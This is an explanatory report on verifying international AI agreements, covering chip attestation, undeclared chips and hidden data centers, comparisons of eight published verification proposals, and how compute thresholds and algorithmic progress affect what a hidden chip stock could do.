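# Undeclared chips and hidden data centers in the verification of AI agreements

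## What hardware attestation checks and what it cannot see

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement follow its rules. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the development of the most powerful AI systems, mostly by controlling the specialized chips those systems need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, explains why chips are preferred over a developer's other resources. Electricity has many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little physical space that accounting for them would be more intrusive.

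In hardware attestation, one of the proposed verification tools, a chip produces a signed statement about its identity, software or activity, which an outsider can check without trusting the chip's owner. Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the company or state whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks, such as another government or an international body. Attestation can give the verifier strong evidence about a chip, but only if the verifier knows the chip exists.

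### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of the chips in this discussion are GPUs (graphics processing units), and the best-known model is the H100 from the American company NVIDIA. Developers connect thousands of AI chips into a cluster so that they can work on one task. Baker and colleagues distinguish the cluster, which is the computing equipment, from the data center, which is the facility that hosts one or more clusters. They also use "cluster" more broadly than engineers usually do, counting chips in many different places as one large-scale cluster if a single entity controls them and they add up to the computing power of thousands of high-end chips. A state could therefore hide a large cluster without constructing a large building.

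FLOP measures the size of a training run in arithmetic operations, while FLOP/s measures how many operations chips perform per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and a thousand such chips do the same work in about 86 seconds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an agreement can set its compute threshold, the level above which its rules apply, in either unit.

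Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses chip specifications, and Epoch AI warns that performance in practice can differ.

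### How a chip attests

Attestation depends on a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm the signature but cannot forge one. NVIDIA describes how the H100 uses these keys. At manufacture, the company burns a different private key into the fuses of each chip and keeps the public key, which it uses to issue a certificate for that chip. When the chip starts with its security features on, it takes measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. A measurement is a short string of digits computed from the code, and it changes if the code changes. The chip signs the set of measurements to produce the attestation report.

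The verifier then traces the device certificate back to NVIDIA's certificate authority, which establishes that NVIDIA made the chip, and checks with an online service that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate. It also confirms the signature on the report and compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware. If everything matches, the verifier knows that the hardware is genuine and the firmware authentic, which is what NVIDIA claims for its attestation service. Today the verifier is usually a cloud customer who wants this assurance before sending private data to a rented machine.

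To help verify an agreement, the signed statement would have to include more information. Baker and colleagues describe workload certificates, in which a chip would sign an account of how it produced a result, for example that a particular model came from particular code and data. A limited version already exists as open-source software. Other proposals would have chips report their approximate location.

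All of this assumes that the owner cannot extract the key or tamper with the measurements, and the security record is poor. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module, and they list NVIDIA among the companies whose protected start-up procedures have failed. MIRI's *Summary*, an account of chip verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cautions that current chip security was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a private key and faking a location. Better engineering might fix these weaknesses and make the reports more trustworthy, but it would not help detect chips that send no reports.

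An attestation check starts when a verifier sends a request to a machine it can reach. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers the switches that connect chips in one of its large server systems, describes an outside verifier logging in to a management controller over a network and collecting the measurements. An owner who wants to stay hidden can leave the controller disconnected. The chip can also compute without attestation. The H100 has a mode with all its confidential-computing features off, which NVIDIA describes as standard operation, and the host machine's controls select the mode. A secret cluster of H100s could train a model for months without signing a report for an outside verifier.

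NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, currently covers only a small share of the world's AI chips. It lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips through software that they install themselves. NVIDIA says that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, so a machine without the software sends nothing. When the software came out, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted its value against smuggling because operators could decline to take part. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, and said that it covered over 100,000 data center GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world total at 20.2 million AI chips. The two figures have different dates and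 the larger one includes other makers' chips, but a rough comparison suggests that the service covers about half a percent of the world's stock.

### Accurate declarations and complete ones

Most verification proposals begin with a declaration, in which the prover tells the verifier which large clusters it owns and what it does with them. Baker and colleagues want declarations to be both correct and complete, and these two properties require different kinds of evidence.

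Suppose a state declares ten data centers with a total of 200,000 AI chips. Inspectors visit all ten and count 200,000 chips, and every chip returns a valid attestation report. The declaration is accurate, but if the state also runs an eleventh data center, it is incomplete. Further checks at the ten declared sites will not reveal the eleventh unless somebody there discloses it or records there indicate another site. A verifier can test a declaration's accuracy by checking each listed item, but needs information from outside the declaration to test its completeness.

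A count of how many chips the state should have would help the verifier detect undeclared ones. If the verifier knew that a state had received 230,000 chips, then 200,000 valid reports would leave 30,000 unaccounted for. Attestation would stop the state from counting one chip twice or passing off a fake as real, and with a full register of device keys, the verifier could identify the missing chips. But the total has to come from sales and production records. If a chip sends no report, the verifier can't tell from that where it is or whether it still works. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that two other methods also rely on a secure supply chain: physical inspections, which mainly aim to keep declared chips from leaving their data centers, and location reports from the chips themselves.

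### Four subgoals and the weakest link

Baker and colleagues turn this distinction into a framework with four subgoals. They adapted it from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. Each subgoal is a claim that the verifier tries to confirm. If all four are true, the prover has not used large-scale computing power in breach of the rules. The table lists each claim with a way to violate it. The chances of detection in the last column are invented to show how the argument works.

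| What the verifier must confirm | How a prover could cheat | Chance of detection (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The prover reports declared uses accurately | It gives a false account of the code or data behind a model | 95% |
| Declared uses have the required properties | It openly declares a model that lacks a required approval and hopes that nobody notices | 95% |
| Declared clusters have no unreported large-scale uses | It trains a secret model on chips that the verifier knows about | 90% |
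| No undeclared large-scale clusters exist | It trains a secret model on chips that the verifier does not know about | 30% |

A cheat has to get past only one of the four checks. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational prover who wants to hide a violation will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the whole system's chance of detection is roughly the lowest figure in the column, 30 percent. Raising that figure to 60 percent would double the system's chance of detection, while raising both 95s to 99.9 would leave it unchanged. If a cheat had to get past all four checks, and the checks were independent, the chance of escape would instead be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.70, or less than one in five thousand.

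Baker and colleagues suggest that workload certificates could serve the first three rows of the table but would leave undeclared clusters as a gap. Better attestation would therefore raise the figures that are already high in the example. Some designs try to cover undeclared clusters with chips that refuse to run prohibited work. The real chances of detection are unknown, and undeclared clusters may not be the weakest point in every system. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten think the literature puts its effort in the wrong place. They sorted the policies in eight published proposals by purpose and found that controlling monitored chips got more attention than either tracking new chips or searching for hidden ones.

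The weakest-link argument is a simplification, and Baker and colleagues qualify it. It ignores cost. A prover might accept a higher risk of detection if the safest way to cheat were very expensive, and a secret data center costs much more than a false report. The argument also leaves out small violations spread over several subgoals. For example, if a rule applies from 10,000 chips upward, a state could run unreported work on 6,000 declared chips and operate another 6,000 in secret, exceeding the threshold in total but not in either part. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as limiting each part to half the overall threshold.

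Whether spreading the violation helps the cheat depends on how correlated the risks of detection are. If two small violations each carry a 20 percent risk and the risks are independent, the verifier has a 36 percent chance of catching at least one, which is worse for the cheat than the 30 percent in the table. If the same informant would reveal either both or neither, the chance stays at 20 percent, which is better for the cheat.

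### Three routes to undeclared chips

A state can build up undeclared chips by keeping back some it already has, diverting new ones, or making its own in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze existing and new chips separately and treat secret factories as a special problem in controlling new production.

When the agreement begins, a state can keep chips back by leaving them out of its first declaration. It bought these chips lawfully, often years earlier, so nobody has to smuggle anything, and the verifier has to reconstruct past sales from records that companies kept for other reasons. Baker and colleagues concede that existing chips would be a challenge for any tracking system, though they think the verifier could perhaps establish the locations and owners of many of them after the fact.

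Diversion can happen at any time afterward. A chip leaves a known factory and then drops out of the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held it and where. It may disappear in transport, through a front company, or from a data center that has already declared it. The verifier at least has a starting point, because someone had a record of the chip before it disappeared. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking of new chips worked perfectly, the verifier would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

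Secret production would leave no such record. The chip might carry no attestation key, or one that the verifier has never seen, so even a complete register of known keys would show nothing missing. Secret production is also the hardest route. A state would need a hidden chip factory and high-bandwidth memory, which only three firms produce. For the most advanced chips, it would need a type of lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today and expect this to hold in the coming years. They add that secret production would become easier if the compute threshold fell far enough for simpler chips to matter.

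### Chips in storage and chips at work

Undeclared chips may also be unused. In its sales figures, Epoch AI counts chips that are delivered and ready for installation, and it notes that bringing them online can take additional time. A gap between deliveries and declared chips therefore does not prove that a secret data center exists, because the missing chips may be in a warehouse, in transit or broken.

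A stored chip draws no power and needs no cooling, so a stockpile can sit in an ordinary building with a few guards. Chips in use need both, along with servers and networks. Epoch AI estimates that this equipment and the facility itself bring an AI data center's power draw to roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate about 10,000 H100-equivalents with a 10-megawatt facility. A verifier can look for signs that someone is supplying that power, removing the heat and maintaining the machines.

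The stockpile is harder to find, but the owner cannot use the chips until they are installed. It lets a state start later, perhaps after a crisis or after inspectors have come to trust the declaration. A rule that covers only the use of chips would leave the stockpile lawful until someone switched it on. A rule on ownership would make it a violation from the start, but the verifier would then have to find chips that give off no heat and sign no reports.

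## How published verification designs deal with undeclared chips

Researchers have proposed two main ways to deal with undeclared chips. A verifier can account for every chip from the factory onward and treat any missing chips as a warning, or it can search for places where hidden chips might be running. Most published designs include some of both, but they differ in which one they rely on more.

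The accounting approach goes back at least to *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, published by Yonadav Shavit in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Shavit for two ideas that later designs took up: tracking each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and rerunning declared work to check that it happened as described. That year Mauricio Baker, later the lead author of the RAND working paper, also published a study of nuclear arms control and its lessons for AI. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists both works among the earlier sources on a central register of AI chips, and cites Baker's study as evidence that states have accepted continuous monitoring in nuclear treaties.

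Later designs add methods for finding chips that their owners leave off the register. The most detailed is a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The table compares it with the two designs from the previous section.

| Design | Methods that carry most of the weight | Main assumptions | What its authors concede |
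|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Tracking chips through a narrow supply chain | Strong political will and wide access for inspectors | Existing chips would be difficult to bring into the system, and a state could probably hide sites of 5,000 chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Chain of custody, with whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as separate checks | Serious violations take thousands of chips and several months | Existing chips would be a challenge, and the effectiveness of human sources is unclear |
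| Scher and colleagues | Compulsory reporting, sales records, whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market | The United States and China both want to stop superintelligence | Gathering chips into declared facilities may not be enough if a state undermines its own search |

### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart plan for a government that might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. The simpler of their two systems could start soon. Under it, states report where their AI chips are, inspectors check a random sample to confirm the chips are there, and cameras and perimeter controls keep the chips from leaving. For new chips, monitoring starts at the factory. National intelligence agencies could also look for undisclosed data centers, but Scher and Thiergart think this search is "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification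 regime".

In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart argue that hidden sites could be small. If developers can train a model across several locations, a state could divide its chips into clusters of about 5,000 and link them over a network. Each cluster would need roughly 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centers worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise the cooling equipment. They also note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more, so a government might not need the public grid.

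Scher and Thiergart also argue that data centers are the wrong thing to regulate. A rule that made states reveal every site above, say, 5 megawatts would cover buildings that run classified government networks and many sites with no AI chips. They cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to computing other than AI, a share that has probably fallen since. Inspectors would look for AI chips once inside anyway, so tracking the chips from the beginning may be easier.

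The last reason is that few companies can make these chips. Fewer than 20 factories produce the leading chip models, so a verifier can watch them much more easily than it can search a country.

This is a strong argument for chips that have yet to be made. It is much weaker for the millions already sold, because nobody has tracked them centrally, so a verifier that prefers tracking still has to search for them. Scher and Thiergart admit that bringing these chips into the system "may be quite difficult". For fitting security devices to old chips, they suggest finding the chips through self-reports, intelligence operations and whistleblowers, and they expect this to be less reliable than controlling new production.

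Tracking also has to be almost continuous, because AI chips look much like other computer hardware from a distance, and Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen ones to be hard to find. If many chips leave the tracking system, the verifier can't count on a search to recover them.

Scher and Thiergart think searching for the buildings might work if only data centers with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered, and in that case they would have a verifier watch both chips and data center construction. Their preference for tracking chips over searching for data centers therefore depends on how much a state could do with several smaller sites.

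### Six layers and the chips they miss

Baker and colleagues also put little weight on searching for buildings. They looked for ways to evade each verification method and asked whether a well-run version of the method could withstand them. They grouped the methods that held up into six "layers". A full version of any one layer should be able to check all four subgoals alone, so the layers can back each other up. The layers don't include satellite images or inspections of suspected sites, which Baker and colleagues class as only supplementary.

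Baker and colleagues object that a state can evade both satellites and inspections. It could put a data center underwater, underground or inside a building that appears to have another purpose, and inspectors can visit a suspected site only after someone has identified it. Splitting the chips among many small sites would make them even harder to find. They do see an indirect benefit in satellites, because the threat of detection can push a state toward hiding methods that cost more and involve more people. For example, few companies know how to build underwater data centers, so a state that hired one would expose its secret to the company's staff.

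Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each with its own way of dealing with undeclared clusters. In the on-chip layer, chips would block prohibited work. Two layers use external devices. One would deal with undeclared clusters through chain of custody, and the other through tamper-proof server enclosures that block prohibited work. The remaining three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think chain of custody and whistleblowers could be effective even against a project spread over relatively small clusters.

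The six layers cover new chips much better than old ones. A factory has to build the lock into a chip, and someone has to fit the enclosure around a server, neither of which is possible for a cluster that the verifier has not found. Baker and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that locking chips would require an earlier, less technical phase in which the verifier tracks down chip factories and perhaps older clusters, so this layer is only partly independent of the others. If a state set chips aside before the agreement and the sales records are poor, chain of custody will not help much either, and the verifier will have to rely mostly on the three human layers.

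Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. Scher and Thiergart are more confident and call whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective". Yet Baker and colleagues give human sources the larger role, treating each one as a check that could be sufficient on its own, while Scher and Thiergart use them to support chip tracking.

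Baker and colleagues are still hopeful overall, concluding that states could eventually verify compliance with substantial redundancy. They outline a plausible response to every evasion tactic they identified, but these proposals are weaker evidence than trials against people trying to cheat. They also acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

### A draft treaty with deadlines

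Scher and colleagues at MIRI had to settle details that the other designs could leave open. Their treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until it could be done safely. Any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. States would give a central technical body a register of these clusters and update it at least every 90 days. They would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until the central body certified their destruction, which would make it harder for a state to write chips off as scrap and then keep them.

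Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden cluster of 50,000 chips can do the same work whether it makes up 1 percent of the world's stock or 0.1 percent. They also don't think voluntary reporting would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

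The treaty requires each government to find the clusters on its own territory, using its legal powers to demand reports, obtain sales records and question technicians. Other governments then have to verify that it searched honestly. The domestic search could be very effective against a company or a private owner, but it may be worthless against a secret state project, since the government responsible for the search is also hiding the chips.

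In an appendix, Scher and colleagues rate 11 methods for each task at six cluster sizes. Mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking, black-market monitoring and whistleblower programs keep the top rating for international checks down to clusters of 16 chips. In the hardest case, a government has a secret project and would not report it truthfully, so verifiers would have to rely on the other three methods. Satellites get the top rating only for clusters of 10,000 chips or more.

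These ratings are the authors' judgments and depend on two assumptions. The first is that even a classified government program probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Smuggling weakens this assumption, and according to the same appendix, smugglers have likely taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The second is that states would sign such a treaty only if concern about AI were widespread, so some people on a secret project would probably share that concern and report the project. This seems reasonable for a treaty with broad public support, but less convincing for a project whose staff believe the other side is cheating too.

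The deadlines also show how hard the smallest clusters would be to find. The treaty text gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit. The appendix has a slower timetable, which allows one day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10 days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. Scher and colleagues mention that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

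The proposal acknowledges that consolidating chips has a major weakness. It offers some assurance but "may not be sufficient" if a country purposefully undermines its own search. For that case, the proposal relies on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections. It also accepts that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

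Even so, Scher and colleagues believe that the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, partly because they think large secret government AI facilities probably do not exist yet. The treaty would also restrict AI research, so a secret project would need hidden researchers as well as hidden chips. If members discovered such a project, the treaty would allow them to disrupt it, using military force as a last resort. However, Scher and colleagues warn that governments may start building secret facilities as they recognize what superintelligence would mean for their power, which could undermine the agreement.

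### Eight proposals compared

Koopmanschap and Barten compare these three designs with five others. Two focus on verification: *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues. The other three are broader proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten left out works that mainly discuss institutions or that introduce a single policy.

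Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three sub-problems, following the structure of the draft treaty. To prevent escape from the control regime, a verifier must make sure that no monitored facility breaks the rules. To prevent uncontrolled resource acquisition, it must get all new chips above the compute threshold into monitored facilities. To detect hidden capacity, it must find all existing chips above the threshold and bring them into monitored facilities too. This design treats new and existing chips separately, whereas Baker and colleagues have a single subgoal for undeclared clusters.

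For each sub-problem, Koopmanschap and Barten list categories of policy and mark which proposals include them. The table adds up their marks.

| Proposal | Monitored facilities (15 categories) | New chips (11 categories) | Hidden capacity (8 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harack and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 3 |
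| Aguirre | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Baker and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Scher and colleagues | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 56 | 34 | 30 |

Wasil and colleagues list satellites, aircraft, electricity monitoring and whistleblower protections as ways to find hidden sites. Harack and colleagues list the same four and add human intelligence and interviews. Both groups also include inspections of chip factories and a register of chip locations. Neither Aguirre nor Al Ramiah and colleagues list any measures for dealing with hidden capacity.

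The totals support the finding that monitored facilities get more attention than hidden capacity, but the gap partly reflects how Koopmanschap and Barten drew the categories. They have almost twice as many categories for monitored facilities as for hidden capacity, and the proposals fill about 47 percent of the available spaces in both cases. Koopmanschap and Barten also put challenge inspections under monitored facilities, although a verifier would use these to visit suspected undeclared sites. Six of the eight proposals include such inspections, among them the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. A mark shows only that a proposal mentions a method, so the totals don't measure how much the proposal says about it.

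Koopmanschap and Barten also criticize the proposals for not assessing whether their methods still work as the compute threshold falls. This is too sweeping, because the draft treaty's appendix rates every method at cluster sizes from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to one, though it reports no measurements.

### Why hidden capacity might decide the outcome

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that the success of verification depends on detecting hidden capacity. If the verifier can't find hidden facilities, it monitors only the chips that their owners choose to show.

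Their argument rests partly on what a verifier can do when other measures fail. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data center is doing, they can have it shut down. If they cannot track new chips, the parties can halt production, because the world has only a handful of the necessary factories and suppliers. Both steps would be very expensive, but Koopmanschap and Barten think they would work. There is no such fallback for hidden data centers, because nobody can shut one down without knowing where it is.

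Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that hidden chips will become harder to find over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so an agreement has to lower its threshold to keep covering the same dangers. A lower threshold makes monitoring known chips more expensive but still possible. It makes searching for hidden ones much harder, because small facilities resemble ordinary buildings and there are many more candidates to check. They call the threshold at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point", and they expect the search for hidden capacity to reach it before the monitoring of known chips does.

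This verdict is based only on technical feasibility. The analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, as well as how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. These omissions make the other two sub-problems look easier than they would be in practice. For example, a government that lets inspectors into its data centers but obstructs them at its chip factories could defeat verification without hiding any existing chips. An agreement could therefore fail for other reasons first, even if hidden capacity is the hardest technical problem.

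Koopmanschap and Barten recommend continued work on all three sub-problems rather than concentrating on hidden capacity, where progress may be harder.

### How far the authors concede the gap

These designs acknowledge, to different degrees, that there may be no reliable way to find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten go furthest, writing that if a state actively conceals its facilities, a verifier cannot rule out hidden ones even in the range from 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. They also caution that there is little research on active concealment and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public studies do not reflect.

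Scher and colleagues concede that the gap exists if a state sabotages its own search, but maintain that the treaty as a whole would work if adopted soon. Scher and Thiergart concede that searching for buildings is unreliable, but they think governments could be confident if they accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified what those chips were doing. Baker and colleagues come closest to rejecting the claim, since they list dealing with undeclared clusters as a subgoal that any of several methods could achieve if the necessary research succeeds. None of them reports a test in which a verifier tried to find chips that a state had deliberately hidden, so the disagreement is about what future systems could do.

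They also differ on how many chips matter. Baker and colleagues care about thousands of high-end chips running for months, and suggest a practical limit might be in the hundreds of thousands. The draft treaty starts at 16. Among the broader proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Miotti and colleagues would cap speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and Aguirre at 10²⁰. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, that is about 10,000 and 100,000 chips. A search method good enough to enforce Aguirre's cap could be useless for enforcing the treaty's 16-chip limit.

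The designs also differ in the level of confidence they require. Baker and colleagues say that a verifier might accept 90 percent confidence that a subgoal holds. Scher and Thiergart would judge a system by how much it slows cheating, and they suggest making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. Suppose a state could have used a million chips openly and hides 10,000. If training time depended only on the number of chips, its secret run would take 100 times as long as the open one. The system would almost meet that standard, even though the verifier never found the 10,000 chips.

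## What a hidden stock of chips could do

Whether 10,000 undetected chips would matter depends on what their owner could do with them. For training a new model, the calculation is short:

computation (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilization × time (seconds)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips run below their peak because they spend part of a training run waiting for data. At 40 percent utilization (the share of peak speed achieved in practice), an H100 averages about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

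| H100s | Computation in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Known model of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 5 years | |
| 100 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 months | |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴) |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10²⁵) |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 hours | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶) |

The DeepSeek figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who describe the model as near the state of the art in August 2025. The two figures for Anthropic's Claude models come from Epoch AI, which inferred the Sonnet figure from benchmark scores and labels the Opus figure speculative.

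The results depend on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years instead of five, because they assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed. They call these settings realistic but optimistic. The owner could also train for longer than 90 days. In a full year, 10,000 H100s would do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training times.

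However, the formula covers only one successful run. Developers also use their chips for experiments (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*), and a secret project would have to run these on the same stock. Spreading the chips over many sites might also lower their utilization.

### The thresholds in the proposals

Four of the eight proposals in the previous section set numerical limits, which Koopmanschap and Barten collect. The third column converts each ban's limit into a number of chips, using the same 90 days and 40 percent.

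| Proposal | Bans training runs above | H100s needed to get there in 90 days | Licenses or monitors runs above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | | |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
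| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | License above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

The bans' limits on total computation differ by a factor of a thousand, so the same hidden stock could badly undermine one agreement and barely affect another. With 10,000 H100s, a state could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in three days, but it would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. A hidden cluster of about that size would also break the speed limit of Miotti and colleagues, long before it could finish a run that exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and a cluster just below it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over nine months.

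Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit to fit their training limits. They calculated that 16 H100s need about a week to reach the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins, so an owner below the limit could do some unmonitored training but would find a banned run impractical. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so most hobbyists would stay below the limit. They also considered how hard sites are to find. They thought that finding sites with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, that the difficulty is unclear at 1,000, and that the search may become quite difficult below 100.

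Companies rarely publish how much compute their largest training runs use, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's list, which predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ranks xAI's Grok 4 highest at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The only figure for Astra is second-hand, a *New York Times* estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP cited in *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026). Matching that in 90 days would take roughly 300,000 H100s. The two highest bans are therefore just above today's largest training runs, while the draft treaty's ban is almost a thousand times below them. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

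### How better methods enlarge a fixed stock

As methods improve, training a model to a given capability takes less computation. Researchers express this algorithmic progress as the factor by which the computation needed falls each year. If the factor is 3, a hidden stock of chips can do next year what would take three times as many chips now.

Estimates of the factor vary widely. The standard one, about 3, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that covers models from 2012 to 2023. Scher and colleagues use it in their treaty. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates, one of them a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper that puts different tests of AI models on one scale, gives about 6.

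The highest estimates are in MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least computation to date, to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median across capability levels is a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment is 60-fold.

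The table applies these rates to a run that would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, or 325,000 H100s for 90 days. The row for 10 uses the best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Yearly factor | H100s needed after one year | H100s needed after two years | Wait until 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108,000 | 36,000 | 3.2 years |
| 6 | 54,000 | 9,000 | 1.9 years |
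| 10 | 33,000 | 3,300 | 1.5 years |
| 16 | 20,000 | 1,300 | 1.3 years |
| 60 | 5,400 | 90 | 0.9 years |

The bottom rows deserve little trust as two-year forecasts because they assume that a very fast rate, measured over a short period, would continue. MIRI Technical Governance Team itself expects a factor of about 20 for the coming year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's guess is 10, with an interval from 2 to 50, and it found published estimates from 1.1 to 300.

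The data are poor. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and the trend line for one capability level may be based on only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked its result by directly comparing models of similar capability. The reductions ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median around 10, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Models can also do well on benchmarks without being equally good at real work. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the numbers were reasonable for the fall in computation needed to reach a given benchmark score, but too high for progress in general.

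Still, the higher estimates are more relevant to a verifier. They describe developers reproducing a capability that somebody else has already reached, which is probably what a secret project with few chips would attempt. Unlike the older estimate of 3, they also include post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one.

A fixed stock might not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some innovations help large training runs far more than small ones. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, against the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. Developers were enlarging their runs throughout that decade, so part of the measured progress came from using the same few innovations at a larger scale, which the owner of a fixed stock can't do. The low figure for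 small runs doesn't mean that small clusters are safe, because a single H100 does 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 25 seconds. The evidence is thin here too, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10²³, as Epoch AI points out.

Better training data may explain much of the rest, and a secret project could benefit from that without inventing anything. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training computation. A state with access to a strong model could use it this way to train more capable models on its hidden chips.

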